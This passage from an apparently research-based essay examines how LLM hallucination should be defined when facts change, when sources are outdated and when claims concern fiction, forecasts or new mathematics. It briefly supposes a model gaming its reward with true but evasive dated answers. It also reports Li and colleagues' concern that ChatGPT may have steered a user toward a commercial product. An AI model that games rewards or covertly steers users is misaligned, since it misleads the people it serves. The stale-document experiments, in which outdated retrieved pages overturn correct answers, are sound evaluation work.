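A developer could also mark outdated answers wrong during training, so that the model learns to abstain instead of giving them. But this works directly only for changes that have already happened. To handle later changes, the model would have to learn which kinds of fact tend to change and treat its answers about them as possibly outdated, even when its confidence is high.

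### Updating the weights

The obvious way to keep a model current is to train it on newer text. However, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) found in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* that models learned examples with new facts more slowly than those with facts they already knew, and became more likely to hallucinate as they learned the new facts.

New facts may also fail to displace the old ones. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, invented 150 facts, such as that a substance called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. They wrote ten sentences stating each fact and trained eight open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on these sentences. They then changed the answer in every sentence and continued training. The models soon gave the new answer to open questions and almost never gave the old one. But when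 asked whether the old answer was correct, they still tended to answer yes, as they did for the new one.

Davidson and colleagues think this is because nothing in the new text indicated that the old fact had ended. Reports of a resignation make this clear, but a new price or software version often appears without mention of the one it replaces. They found a similar pattern with the weekly Billboard song chart. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 were worse at rejecting a song that had held the position in question in an adjacent week than at rejecting another song from the top ten. This is weaker evidence about updating, because each week's chart stays true of its own week and the models may have mixed up the dates.

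A model trained on texts about both Anna Berg's years in office and her resignation could name her successor when a user asks who is prime minister, but say yes when a user asks whether Berg is prime minister. The second reply is false, so it is a hallucination under the current-reality definition. It is also a hallucination under the source-consistency definition if newer training texts override older ones.

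Further training can also damage unrelated knowledge. When Davidson and colleagues continued training their models on other facts, the models quickly lost the ability to state the invented ones, though they could recognise them for longer. Liu, Cao and Li (2026), in *RAG or Learning?*, found a similar cost with real events. They collected dated facts from January 2024 to October 2025 about changeable subjects such as company leaders and sports transfers, and tested ways of supplying these facts to models whose training data ended in 2023. The results for Llama 3.1 8B, the only model on which they tried every method, were as follows:

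| Method | Questions about events before 2024 | Questions about one dated fact from 2024–25 | Questions that combine several dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 46% | 11% | 1% |
| Fine-tuning on the new facts | 35% | 71% | 4% |
| Plain retrieval | 11% | 80% | 40% |
| Chronos, retrieval arranged as a timeline | 50% | 92% | 64% |

Fine-tuning taught the model many new facts but reduced its accuracy on older ones, and it barely helped with questions such as who had been the world's richest person at any point in 2024. ROME, which edits the particular weights thought to store a fact, did worse than leaving the model unchanged. After ROME, the model scored 3% on single new facts and 11% on old ones.

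Plain retrieval lowered accuracy even more on questions about the past, but much of that drop came from the design of the test. The document store covered only 2024 and 2025, so a question about the richest person in March 2014 could retrieve only later names. Chronos, the researchers' own method, asks the model to recall relevant older events and places them on a timeline with the retrieved ones. When they removed that step from the GPT-4o version, accuracy on older events dropped from 64% to 6%. Retrieval therefore need not override what a model knows about the past, as long as the system also draws on that knowledge.

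### Old documents and new ones

Retrieval helps a model keep up only if the documents are up to date. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) tested the effect of outdated documents, using 317 reversals they collected in medicine, law, software and online platform policies. One was the US Supreme Court's 2024 decision to end the Chevron doctrine, under which judges had deferred to federal agencies for four decades. They asked the model questions about these reversals without a document, kept the questions it answered correctly, and asked them again with a single outdated document in the prompt.

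The document changed 30% of a Llama model's right answers to wrong ones and 37% of a Qwen model's. These figures rose to 66% and 75% when the prompt also instructed the models to follow the document if it conflicted with their prior knowledge. These percentages are based on just over 50 questions per model. In a separate stress test, GPT-5.5 abandoned 74 of its 83 right answers to medical questions, so a well-informed model can be vulnerable too. When the document was up to date, four open models followed it in 97% to 100% of trials.

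A developer who trains for the source-consistency definition rewards the model for following the prompt, which is the behaviour that caused these errors. A developer who trains for the current-reality definition has to teach the model to reject some documents instead, including ones that the user has told it to trust.

Printing dates on the documents doesn't solve the problem. For 50 of the reversals, Ahmed and colleagues kept the document the same and changed only the date on which the question was supposedly asked, so that the guidance was either still in force or already superseded. The models' answers changed little. When the prompt stated when the guidance had stopped applying, Qwen 2.5 72B switched to the newer answer in all 50 cases, and Llama 3.1 70B did so in 47 or 50, depending on the format. Smaller models improved less. A publication date doesn't show when guidance stopped applying,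 since a law from 1990 may still be in force and medical advice from last month may already be out of date.

Web searches usually return old and new pages together, and models cope with that better. In *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models 144 questions about fast-changing facts. GPT-5.4 did best, answering 49% correctly from memory and 70% with its own web search. For each failure they reviewed, they checked whether the search had found the necessary evidence. They then reran the model with only the right documents and, if it then answered correctly, again with the other search results added.

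GPT-5.4 reasoned incorrectly from the documents in 89% of its reviewed failures, and 28% involved a bad query or a search that missed the evidence. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 100% and 23%. The figures overlap because one answer can fail in both ways. The questions were very hard, since writers had revised 64 of the 144 questions until leading models failed. Search may account for a larger share of failures on easier questions.

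Hu and colleagues also gave GPT-5.4-mini fixed sets of documents. With only the right documents, it answered 71% of the questions correctly. Adding outdated pages cut this to 65%, a far smaller effect than in Ahmed and colleagues' experiment, probably because the model could still compare them with the right page. Accuracy fell to 56% when the researchers mixed in pages that answered a slightly different question, such as one about the United States instead of the world. It fell to 43% when they also added fabricated pages and old pages with new dates. A model can often deal with outdated pages by preferring the newest one, but this fails when the newest page answers a different question or has a false date.

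Search can make a model less accurate. GPT-5.4 answered 41% of questions correctly with a search tool from another company, Tavily, fewer than it did from memory. Qwen3.8-27B rose from 17% to 40% with the same tool. The results may differ because GPT-5.4 already had more right answers that search could turn into wrong ones.

### Memory that retires old facts

A system that keeps its own store of facts can mark a fact as outdated when it stops being true. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (Yadav, 2026) describes such a system, MemStrata, intended mainly for coding assistants that work on the same project for months. Ordinary retrieval fetches the stored texts whose meaning is closest to the question. "The timeout is 1800 seconds" and "the timeout is 3600 seconds" are almost equally close to a question about the timeout, so ordinary retrieval returns both without indicating which is current.

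In a first test, Yadav found that a similarity measure couldn't detect when one statement replaces another. On average, statements that contradicted a stored fact were slightly more similar to it (0.81, where 1 is identical) than rewordings of it (0.80), because changing one number alters a sentence less than rephrasing it does.

MemStrata instead breaks each statement into a subject, a relation and a value. If a new statement has the same subject and relation as a stored one but a different value, the system records an end date for the old one and stops retrieving it. Yadav tested this on function names, settings, software versions and programming interfaces that had changed. When the model had to answer, it gave the old value 15% to 40% of the time with ordinary retrieval, depending on the test, and 0% to 3% of the time with MemStrata.

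Yadav makes the product, and the tests were small, with 20 to 30 changes each. Ordinary retrieval also had little chance in them, because the old and new statements had no dates and differed only in the value. Only a system that tracked their order of arrival could tell which was newer. Showing the model when each statement was stored might have closed much of the gap. On messier text, where a sentence may contain several values, MemStrata extracted the facts correctly only about 44% of the time.

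The rule assumes that a subject has one value at a time, so it could wrongly retire the entry for the first of two chief executives who share the job. It also assumes that articles arrive in the order the events happened. If the system reads about Anna Berg's resignation and then reads an article from the year before, it will list her as prime minister again. Using each article's date would avoid this, and Yadav plans to add those dates.

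### Rewards that go out of date

Reinforcement learning needs something to mark answers against, usually an answer key, which can go out of date. Suppose a developer uses Gao and colleagues' reward with a key that still names Anna Berg, although the model already knows her successor. In eight attempts, the model names the successor six times, names Berg once and abstains once. "Berg" earns 1 point and the other seven replies each lose 1, so training pushes the model back to the old answer. If none of the attempts names Berg, the program treats the question as one the model can't answer and rewards abstaining, so the model learns to say "I don't know" even though it knows the successor's name.

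This example follows from the scoring rule, not from an experiment, and the effect on a model's overall accuracy is probably small. Jiang and colleagues estimated that about 2.5% of the answers in Natural Questions are out of date. If the same share holds for the 19,200 training examples, about 480 of them would train the model on outdated answers. But those examples all concern facts that can change, which is where a developer who follows the current-reality definition most needs the model to improve.

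An outdated answer key could do more harm to a model that is learning to search. Zhang and colleagues took their questions from sets released between 2018 and 2022. If a model searched today's web but was rewarded for matching a 2018 answer key, it would lose a point whenever it gave an answer that had changed since then, and could learn to ignore its search results.

Training with an up-to-date answer key only postpones the problem. If a developer rewards the answer "Anna Berg" on Monday, the model becomes more likely to name her and less likely to abstain, and both effects persist after she resigns that night. An editor can correct the key in a minute on Tuesday, but updating the model's weights takes another round of training.

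A reward stays correct for longer if the question specifies its own reference world. A developer can give the model a set of dated reports, state the date, and reward the answer that the reports support. "According to these reports, who was prime minister on 3 March 2024?" will always have the same right answer. Training for source consistency has this practical advantage even for a developer who prefers the current-reality definition. The model can use old reports to practise working out which fact was in force, and retrieval can supply new reports when people use the model. Ahmed and colleagues' reversals would suit this kind of practice, particularly the 50 for which official sources state when the old guidance ended.

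### Adding a date or checking first

A developer could teach the model to date its claims. "As of September 2023, Anna Berg is prime minister" will stay true, so the developer can keep rewarding it, and the model can say it without a search. However, a model rewarded only for true dated claims could learn to answer a question about the latest Summer Olympics by saying that London hosted them in 2012, which is true but doesn't answer the question. To prevent this, the reward would also have to measure whether the reply answers a question about the present, and the developer would still need current facts to check that. Models are also poor at dates, as the TDBench results showed.

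The alternative is to train the model to check before it answers. Its confidence is a bad guide to what has changed, so whether it checks should depend on the kind of fact and the time since its training cutoff. It should look up who holds an office even when its confidence is high, but it doesn't need to look up the capital of Australia.

In the earlier illustration, a two-year-old model that looks up all 100 of its statements finds about 10 to correct, and the other 90 searches confirm statements that were already right. Some searches may also turn right answers into wrong ones. Suppose a share f of them return only an outdated document, which overturns 30% of right answers, as it did for Ahmed and colleagues' Llama model, and the rest return a current document, which the model follows. About 37 × f statements are then false after checking, compared with 9.8 without it, so fewer than 4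 are false if a tenth of the searches return only an outdated document. Checking stops reducing the number of false statements when f reaches about a quarter, or about a seventh if the model is told to trust its documents.

Training a model to check current sources is hard because its memory is often still right at the time of training. A model whose training data ends in September 2023 gains nothing by searching if the practice questions are also about September 2023. To teach it to search, the practice questions have to include facts that changed after the cutoff, or the reward has to penalise answers given without current evidence, even when they are right.

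The model can also combine the two habits. If a search finds nothing newer than the training data, the model can reply that Berg was prime minister in September 2023 and that it found no later information. That reply is true and agrees with the model's sources, so it isn't a hallucination under either the current-reality or the source-consistency definition. A test whose answer key contains only the successor's name would still mark it wrong.

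## Statements that have no settled present fact

On any given day, either Anna Berg is prime minister or she isn't, and a tester can find out which. Many answers are harder to compare with the present state of the world, because they concern a novel, tomorrow's weather or a theorem, or because they depend on what someone means by "close". The three definitions often disagree about them:

| Statement | Accuracy-based | Current-reality | Source-consistency |
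|---|---|---|---|
| "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street" | Right if the key follows the stories | False if taken literally, but true of the stories | Not a hallucination |
| "It will rain in Oslo tomorrow" | No mark until tomorrow | Perhaps neither true nor false today | Depends on the weather reports in the prompt |
| "The museum is close", of one 10 km away | Depends on who wrote the key | Depends on what "close" means | Not a hallucination if a source calls it close |
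| "Julius Caesar had an even number of hairs when he died" | No reliable key is possible | True or false, but nobody can tell which | Hallucination, since nothing supports it |
| A correct finding that nobody has published | Wrong if the key follows older work | Not a hallucination | Hallucination, unless it follows from published work |
| An expert consensus that is in fact mistaken | Right if the key follows the experts | Hallucination | Not a hallucination |

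### Fiction and imagined worlds

Liu and colleagues open their paper with a prompt that gives Sherlock Holmes's address as 221B Baker Street. A user asks where Holmes lives, and the model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who studies summaries might call the reply a hallucination because it contradicts the prompt, while one who studies general questions might accept it because it is true.

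Taken literally, the current-reality definition allows this unhelpful reply and rules out "221B Baker Street", since no such detective lives there. The obvious fix is to read the answer as short for "In Arthur Conan Doyle's stories, Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street", which is a true claim about real books. If a user asks for a new story, its sentences shouldn't count as claims, because the model isn't asserting that the events happened.

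A grader has to judge every claim in an answer about fiction by the same world, either the real one or the fictional one. In another of Liu and colleagues' examples, a user places Freedonia on the east coast above New York and asks for its capital. According to a retrieved document, Freedonia is a fictional country in a Marx Brothers film and has no real capital. The model answers that the capital is Freedstadt and that two million people live in Freedonia. Liu and colleagues mark the capital as false but the population as "unknown", because nobody knows the population in the fictional world. They judged the capital by the real world and the population by the film's. Both claims are false in the real world, and the document doesn't give enough information to judge either one in the film's world.

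Users also ask about past beliefs and imagined situations. If a user asks what doctors in 1800 thought caused malaria, the right answer is "bad air", even though bad air doesn't cause it. Liu and colleagues mention the question of whether birds could still fly if gravity doubled. A marker can't find the answer by observing today's world and has to work out what would follow, which depends on details the user left out. Doubled gravity would also compress the atmosphere, and denser air gives wings more lift. The source-consistency definition suits such questions better because it already gives priority to what the prompt supposes.

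### Forecasts and probabilities

Philosophers have disagreed since Aristotle about whether a statement about the future is already true or false, and either answer gives the current-reality definition an unattractive result. If such statements are not yet true or false, "It will rain in Oslo tomorrow" can't be false when a model generates it, so no forecast counts as a hallucination. If they are already true or false, even a forecast based on good evidence is a hallucination whenever the weather turns out differently.

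It is more practical to separate a prediction from what the model says about the present. "Forecasters expect rain in Oslo tomorrow" is true or false today, and a model that makes up such a forecast hallucinates even if it rains. A tester can score a prediction of rain the next day, as a test of forecasting.

Hedged claims cause a similar problem. Liu and colleagues exclude "X is likely true" from their framework but would include "X is 70% likely to be true", which they consider falsifiable. But a single event can't falsify it, because a 70% chance is compatible with X happening or not happening, so a tester needs many such claims. If a model gives a 70% chance to each of 100 unrelated events and only 40 of them happen, its figures were almost certainly too high, because chance alone would rarely move the total more than about ten from 70. Even then, the error is in the set as a whole, whereas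 Liu and colleagues' definition requires a single false claim. A single probability claim can be false by itself if the reference world fixes the probability, as with "A fair die has a 70% chance of landing on six."

### Opinions and claims nobody can check

Sometimes everyone agrees on the facts but not on what a word means. In the September 2025 blog post *Defining hallucination is not straightforward*, Reiter asks whether describing a tourist attraction 10 km away as close is a hallucination. Readers also disagreed about a computer-written report that credited most of the damage in a basketball game to one team's "frontcourt". Some took the word to cover three players and others two, so only some considered the sentence a hallucination. A tester can settle cases like these by defining the word in advance.

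Political and moral judgments are harder to check. Van Deemter (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Defining Hallucination*, asks who could say what is objectively true in a political essay. In a pilot study of advertisements, van Deemter's group encouraged annotators to overlook phrases such as "This place has an amazing atmosphere", because they would be difficult to prove false in court. That rule works for the other definitions too, as long as markers still check factual claims about opinions. For example, markers would skip "The tax is unfair" but check "Most economists call the tax unfair".

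Unlike a matter of opinion, the number of hairs on Caesar's head had a true answer, but nobody can recover it. If many models guess whether the number was odd or even, those that guess correctly haven't hallucinated under the current-reality definition, but nobody can tell which ones they are. The source-consistency definition is more useful here because it counts every such guess as a hallucination.

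Markers can sometimes detect a falsehood without knowing the truth. Reiter gives the example of a medical consultation summary that includes both "no family history of bowel issues" and the statement that the patient's father had colon cancer. One of these statements must be false. Under Liu and colleagues' definition, a marker who knows nothing else about the family would label each statement "unknown" and find no hallucination. To catch the error, the marker has to treat the two statements as one claim.

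### A theorem before and after its proof

Mathematics isn't empirical, so a definition that mentions only empirical reality would not apply to "7 × 8 = 54". The simplest solution is to count mathematical facts as part of the world at every date. These facts never change, although the record of what mathematicians have proved goes out of date as they prove more.

The *Jacobian conjecture*, which had been open since 1939, is a recent example. It concerns functions that take several numbers and return equally many, using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. The *Jacobian determinant* of such a function measures how much it stretches or shrinks space around each point. According to the conjecture, if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another function of the same kind can reverse the first. On 20 July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced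 a counterexample in three dimensions, found with the company's model Claude Fable 5. The two-dimensional case is still open.

Four claims about the three-dimensional case show how truth and the record can differ:

| Claim | In May 2026 | In August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| "The conjecture is true." | False | False |
| "The conjecture is false." | True, but nobody had shown it | True |
| "The conjecture is an open problem." | True | False |
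| "Someone has disproved the conjecture." | False | True |

The first two claims are about mathematics, and their truth values do not change. The last two are about mathematicians, and their truth values changed in July, just as the truth value of a claim about Berg's office changed when she resigned.

*Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* (Cook, 2026) describes an exchange with Claude a day or two after the announcement. Cook asked whether most mathematicians had believed the conjecture before the counterexample. Claude replied that the question's premise wasn't quite right, because nobody had found a counterexample and the problem was still open. It offered to look into it if Cook had a source. Like "Tokyo", the reply was outdated, so it was a hallucination under the current-reality definition.

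Under the source-consistency definition, whether Claude hallucinated depends on whether an answer must respect the premise of the user's question. If it must, Claude hallucinated when it rejected the counterexample. But by the same rule, a model with no other document would have to accept that Freedonia lies above New York. Always trusting the user is therefore wrong for Freedonia, but always trusting the training data instead gives the wrong result for the conjecture.

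### Truth and accepted knowledge

Some surveys define hallucination as conflict with "established world knowledge". Suppose a model had said in May 2026 that the Jacobian conjecture was false in three dimensions. Established knowledge didn't yet include a counterexample, so a marker who treated that knowledge as complete would have called this correct claim a hallucination. A more cautious marker would have marked it "unknown", since the question was open.

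Marking answers by expert opinion doesn't help when experts lean the wrong way. Paul Erdős's *unit distance conjecture* proposed a limit on how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that human experts largely agreed with Erdős and tried harder to prove the conjecture than to disprove it. An OpenAI model then disproved it. Until then, a marker who followed expert opinion would have accepted the mistaken conjecture and called its denial a hallucination.

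The current-reality definition reverses both verdicts. A model that stated Erdős's conjecture as a fact was already hallucinating, even though nobody could have shown that it was at the time. This seems harsh, but it follows from defining hallucination by truth instead of evidence.

Philosophers who define truth as what people agree on usually mean something more demanding than current agreement, so their view does not easily support a defender of accepted knowledge. Li, Yi and Chen (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, summarise the *consensus theory* of truth as the view that a claim is true if a community would agree on it under ideal conditions. Mathematicians who had not yet seen Alpöge's function were not in ideal conditions for judging the Jacobian conjecture.

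In the natural sciences, someone sometimes knows the truth but hasn't published it. Researchers asked Google's AI system Co-Scientist how mobile pieces of DNA that carry antibiotic-resistance genes spread across so many species of bacteria. *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* reports that the system's top-ranked hypothesis was that they use the tails of various viruses. The researchers had already confirmed this in experiments that took years. Horizons' *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses* (2025) says they had withheld the result because of a pending patent. According to *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, the system took two days to produce the hypothesis.

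Co-Scientist offered a hypothesis rather than an assertion. If a chatbot had asserted the same thing, a marker using only published work would not have found it stated there, but the laboratory could have confirmed it at once. Under the source-consistency definition, the claim would be a sound conclusion if published work was enough to support the inference, and a lucky guess otherwise.

### Evidence for a new claim

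A marker who can't rely on the existing record needs some other way to recognise a correct discovery. For the Jacobian conjecture, this is unusually easy. Alpöge's function takes the numbers x, y and z and gives out three numbers:

(1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

2x − 3x²y − x³z

These come to −1/4, 0 and 0 at both (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2). For instance, at the second point the last line gives 2 + 4.5 − 6.5 = 0. Since two different points go to the same place, no function can send both back to where they started. The only other step is a routine calculation to check that the Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere.

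The function was much harder to find than to check. Terence Tao notes in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog What's new, that more than a thousand terms of the determinant could have been non-zero, but all of them cancel. But a marker doesn't need to know how the model found the function. In *A five-variable counterexample to the Hessian conjecture*, Meng and Yang (2026) cite Alpöge's announcement only for the function and its origin. They check the function's properties themselves, then use it to disprove a related conjecture in five variables.

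Proofs that run to hundreds of pages are harder to judge, and a mathematician's reputation is a poor guide to whether a proof is correct. Monash Lens' *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'* notes that two famous mathematicians, Beniamino Segre and Wolfgang Gröbner, each claimed to have proved the Jacobian conjecture before others found subtle errors. A *proof assistant*, a program that checks every logical step, is more reliable than reputation.

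Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, used the proof assistant Isabelle to check Alpöge's function. A proof assistant can confirm a proof of the wrong statement, so they also used it to prove that the quantities in their determinant were the function's actual derivatives and that the function has no polynomial inverse. They extended the result to every higher dimension but made no claim about dimension two.

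The evidence for some claims is still incomplete. *OpenAI Math* (Fortnow, 2026) lists well over a hundred papers in computer science and mathematics by an unreleased OpenAI model. They are at different stages of verification, and OpenAI warns that some of those without a computer-checked proof "could have issues". Until someone checks such a result, a marker should record "unknown". If it turns out to be correct, it was correct when the model wrote it, so the marker should revise the earlier verdict.

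The source-consistency definition works less well for theorems. It counts whatever follows from the training data as supported, and every theorem follows from axioms found in any large collection of mathematics textbooks. Even a lucky guess that the Jacobian conjecture is false would therefore count as supported.

Contradictions in the training data make this worse. Van Deemter points out that if we treat all the data behind a model's answer as its source, that source tends to contradict itself, and in classical logic everything follows from a contradiction. No answer would then count as a hallucination if the definition were applied strictly. A usable version has to require support that someone can produce. A model that says "The conjecture is false" meets this requirement if it also gives Alpöge's function, but not if it makes the claim alone.

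### Accurate statements that mislead

A statement can be true by every test described so far and still leave the reader with a false belief. In Reiter's main example, a report on a basketball game says that Marc Gasol led the Grizzlies with 18 points and then that Isaiah Thomas added 15. Thomas did score 15 points, but for the other team. Most readers would assume the two men were teammates.

Reiter proposes counting as a hallucination any statement that leads the reader to believe something false, even if it is literally true. This would include a true answer that states its date, such as one about Anna Berg "as of September 2023", if a hurried reader took it as current.

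The difficulty is that the same sentence would be a hallucination for one reader but not for another, since a basketball fan who knows which team Thomas played for isn't misled. Readers can also draw silly conclusions that no writer could have prevented. A tester could ask instead what an ordinary reader would reasonably take the text to say. By that test, the basketball report falsely implies that Thomas played for the Grizzlies. All three definitions could cover this implied claim without changing what they compare claims with.

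Van Deemter also wants evaluators to consider what a text conveys, which can show that an apparent error isn't one. A forecast of "wall-to-wall sunshine" mentions walls that aren't in the weather data, but nobody takes the phrase literally.

### What a text leaves out

People also draw conclusions from omissions. If a weather forecast doesn't mention a hurricane, van Deemter notes, listeners may conclude that none is coming. The inference is reasonable because they expect a forecaster to report any hurricane. If one then strikes, the forecast has misinformed them without containing a false sentence. A *half-truth* misleads in a similar way, as when someone boasts of a permanent job at a company without adding that the company is almost bankrupt.

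Existing classifications handle omission poorly even in simple tasks. Van Deemter considers software that turns a database entry describing a restaurant as Italian and cheap into a sentence. One scheme, by Dušek and Kasner, calls the output a hallucination if it doesn't follow from the entry, and an omission if the entry doesn't follow from the output. A second scheme, used by Ji and colleagues, divides hallucinations into intrinsic and extrinsic.

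| Output | Relation to the entry | Dušek and Kasner | Ji and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| "An Italian restaurant" | Too weak | Omission | Not covered |
| "An affordable vegetarian Italian restaurant" | Too strong | Hallucination | Extrinsic |
| "A vegetarian restaurant" | Neither follows from the other | Both | Extrinsic |
| "An affordable Norwegian restaurant" | Contradicts it | Both | Intrinsic |

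Each scheme groups different kinds of error together. Dušek and Kasner's puts the vegetarian restaurant in the same category as the Norwegian one, although only the Norwegian one contradicts the entry. Ji and colleagues' puts an output that adds a detail in the same category as one that also drops the cuisine and the price. Van Deemter's scheme uses the four relations in the second column, plus a perfect match, and adds categories for outputs that contradict themselves and for those that give no information, such as "Italian or not".

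This scheme applies in full only when the software is supposed to express everything in its input. A summary has to leave things out, so a tester must decide which omissions matter. A chatbot answering an open question has no such input, and the number of true things it leaves out is unlimited. An omission can count as an error only if the user needed the missing information or could reasonably expect it. For example, an answer about how to vote might leave out a step that voters must complete or officials could reject their ballots.

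### Does accuracy measure harm?

Li, Yi and Chen go further and argue that regulators and developers misjudge harm by relying on accuracy. They describe an *accuracy paradox*, in which efforts to make models more accurate can create new harms or worsen old ones. One reason is that people trust a model more as it improves and check its answers less, so the remaining errors are more likely to go unnoticed.

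More errors can go uncaught when a model becomes more accurate, if users check its answers less often. Suppose a model's error rate falls from 10% to 2%, while the share of answers that users check falls from 90% to 10%. If every check catches any error, the share of answers with an uncaught error rises from 1% to 1.8%. But if users still check more than half of the answers, fewer errors get through than before, so whether the paradox occurs depends on how people behave.

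Li and colleagues' other main reason is that an answer can influence people without containing an error. They cite users who reported that ChatGPT had recommended a nutrition programme, with a working link, during a conversation about sushi. An OpenAI engineer attributed such cases to hallucination. Li and colleagues respond that a commercial motive is hard to rule out, and that the product, price and link can all be correct while the answer still steers the user. They have similar worries about questions of opinion, where a model can favour one side through its tone or emphasis.

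Li and colleagues are less convincing when they argue that higher accuracy makes language models' answers more plausible but not better grounded in truth, because the models predict likely words. How a model produces a claim doesn't determine whether anyone can verify it. Alpöge's function came from a language model, and anyone can check it by substituting numbers.

### How wide can a definition be?

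Besides false and invented claims, Li and colleagues' list of hallucinations includes flattery, a subservient tone, oversimplification, a false impression of consensus, and worse answers to badly written prompts. These may all be real faults, but a definition that covers all of them is of little use for measurement. If one model makes 8 inventions and 2 flattering remarks in 100 replies, and another makes 2 inventions and 8 flattering remarks, both score 10, but a lawyer looking for court cases should prefer the second. A developer could also improve the score by making the model less polite, without preventing any invented citations.

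A broad definition also makes verdicts less consistent. Two people with the same records will usually agree on whether Thomas scored 15 points, but they may disagree on whether a report about him is misleading or whether a tone is subservient. Van Deemter expects annotators to disagree substantially if they try to identify half-truths and withheld information in essays. If scores vary more between annotators than between models, they can't be used to rank the models.

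Liu and colleagues distinguish hallucinations from other errors more strictly, writing that "we do not call every wrong answer a hallucination". Counting an output as a hallucination only when it conflicts with a stated reference world makes labels easier to reproduce, but a test built this way would miss the basketball report unless its designers counted implied claims.

A narrow count can also mislead. Reiter points out that if a medical summary wrongly states that the patient was vomiting, the patient may get the wrong care, whereas the same mistake about the patient's wife probably does no harm. A system with more hallucinations can therefore be safer if fewer of them are serious. This is a reason to record each error's severity, but not to call every harmful reply a hallucination.

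Testers can measure other faults without calling them hallucinations. De la Fuente and colleagues, for example, counted incomplete replies about voting separately from false ones.
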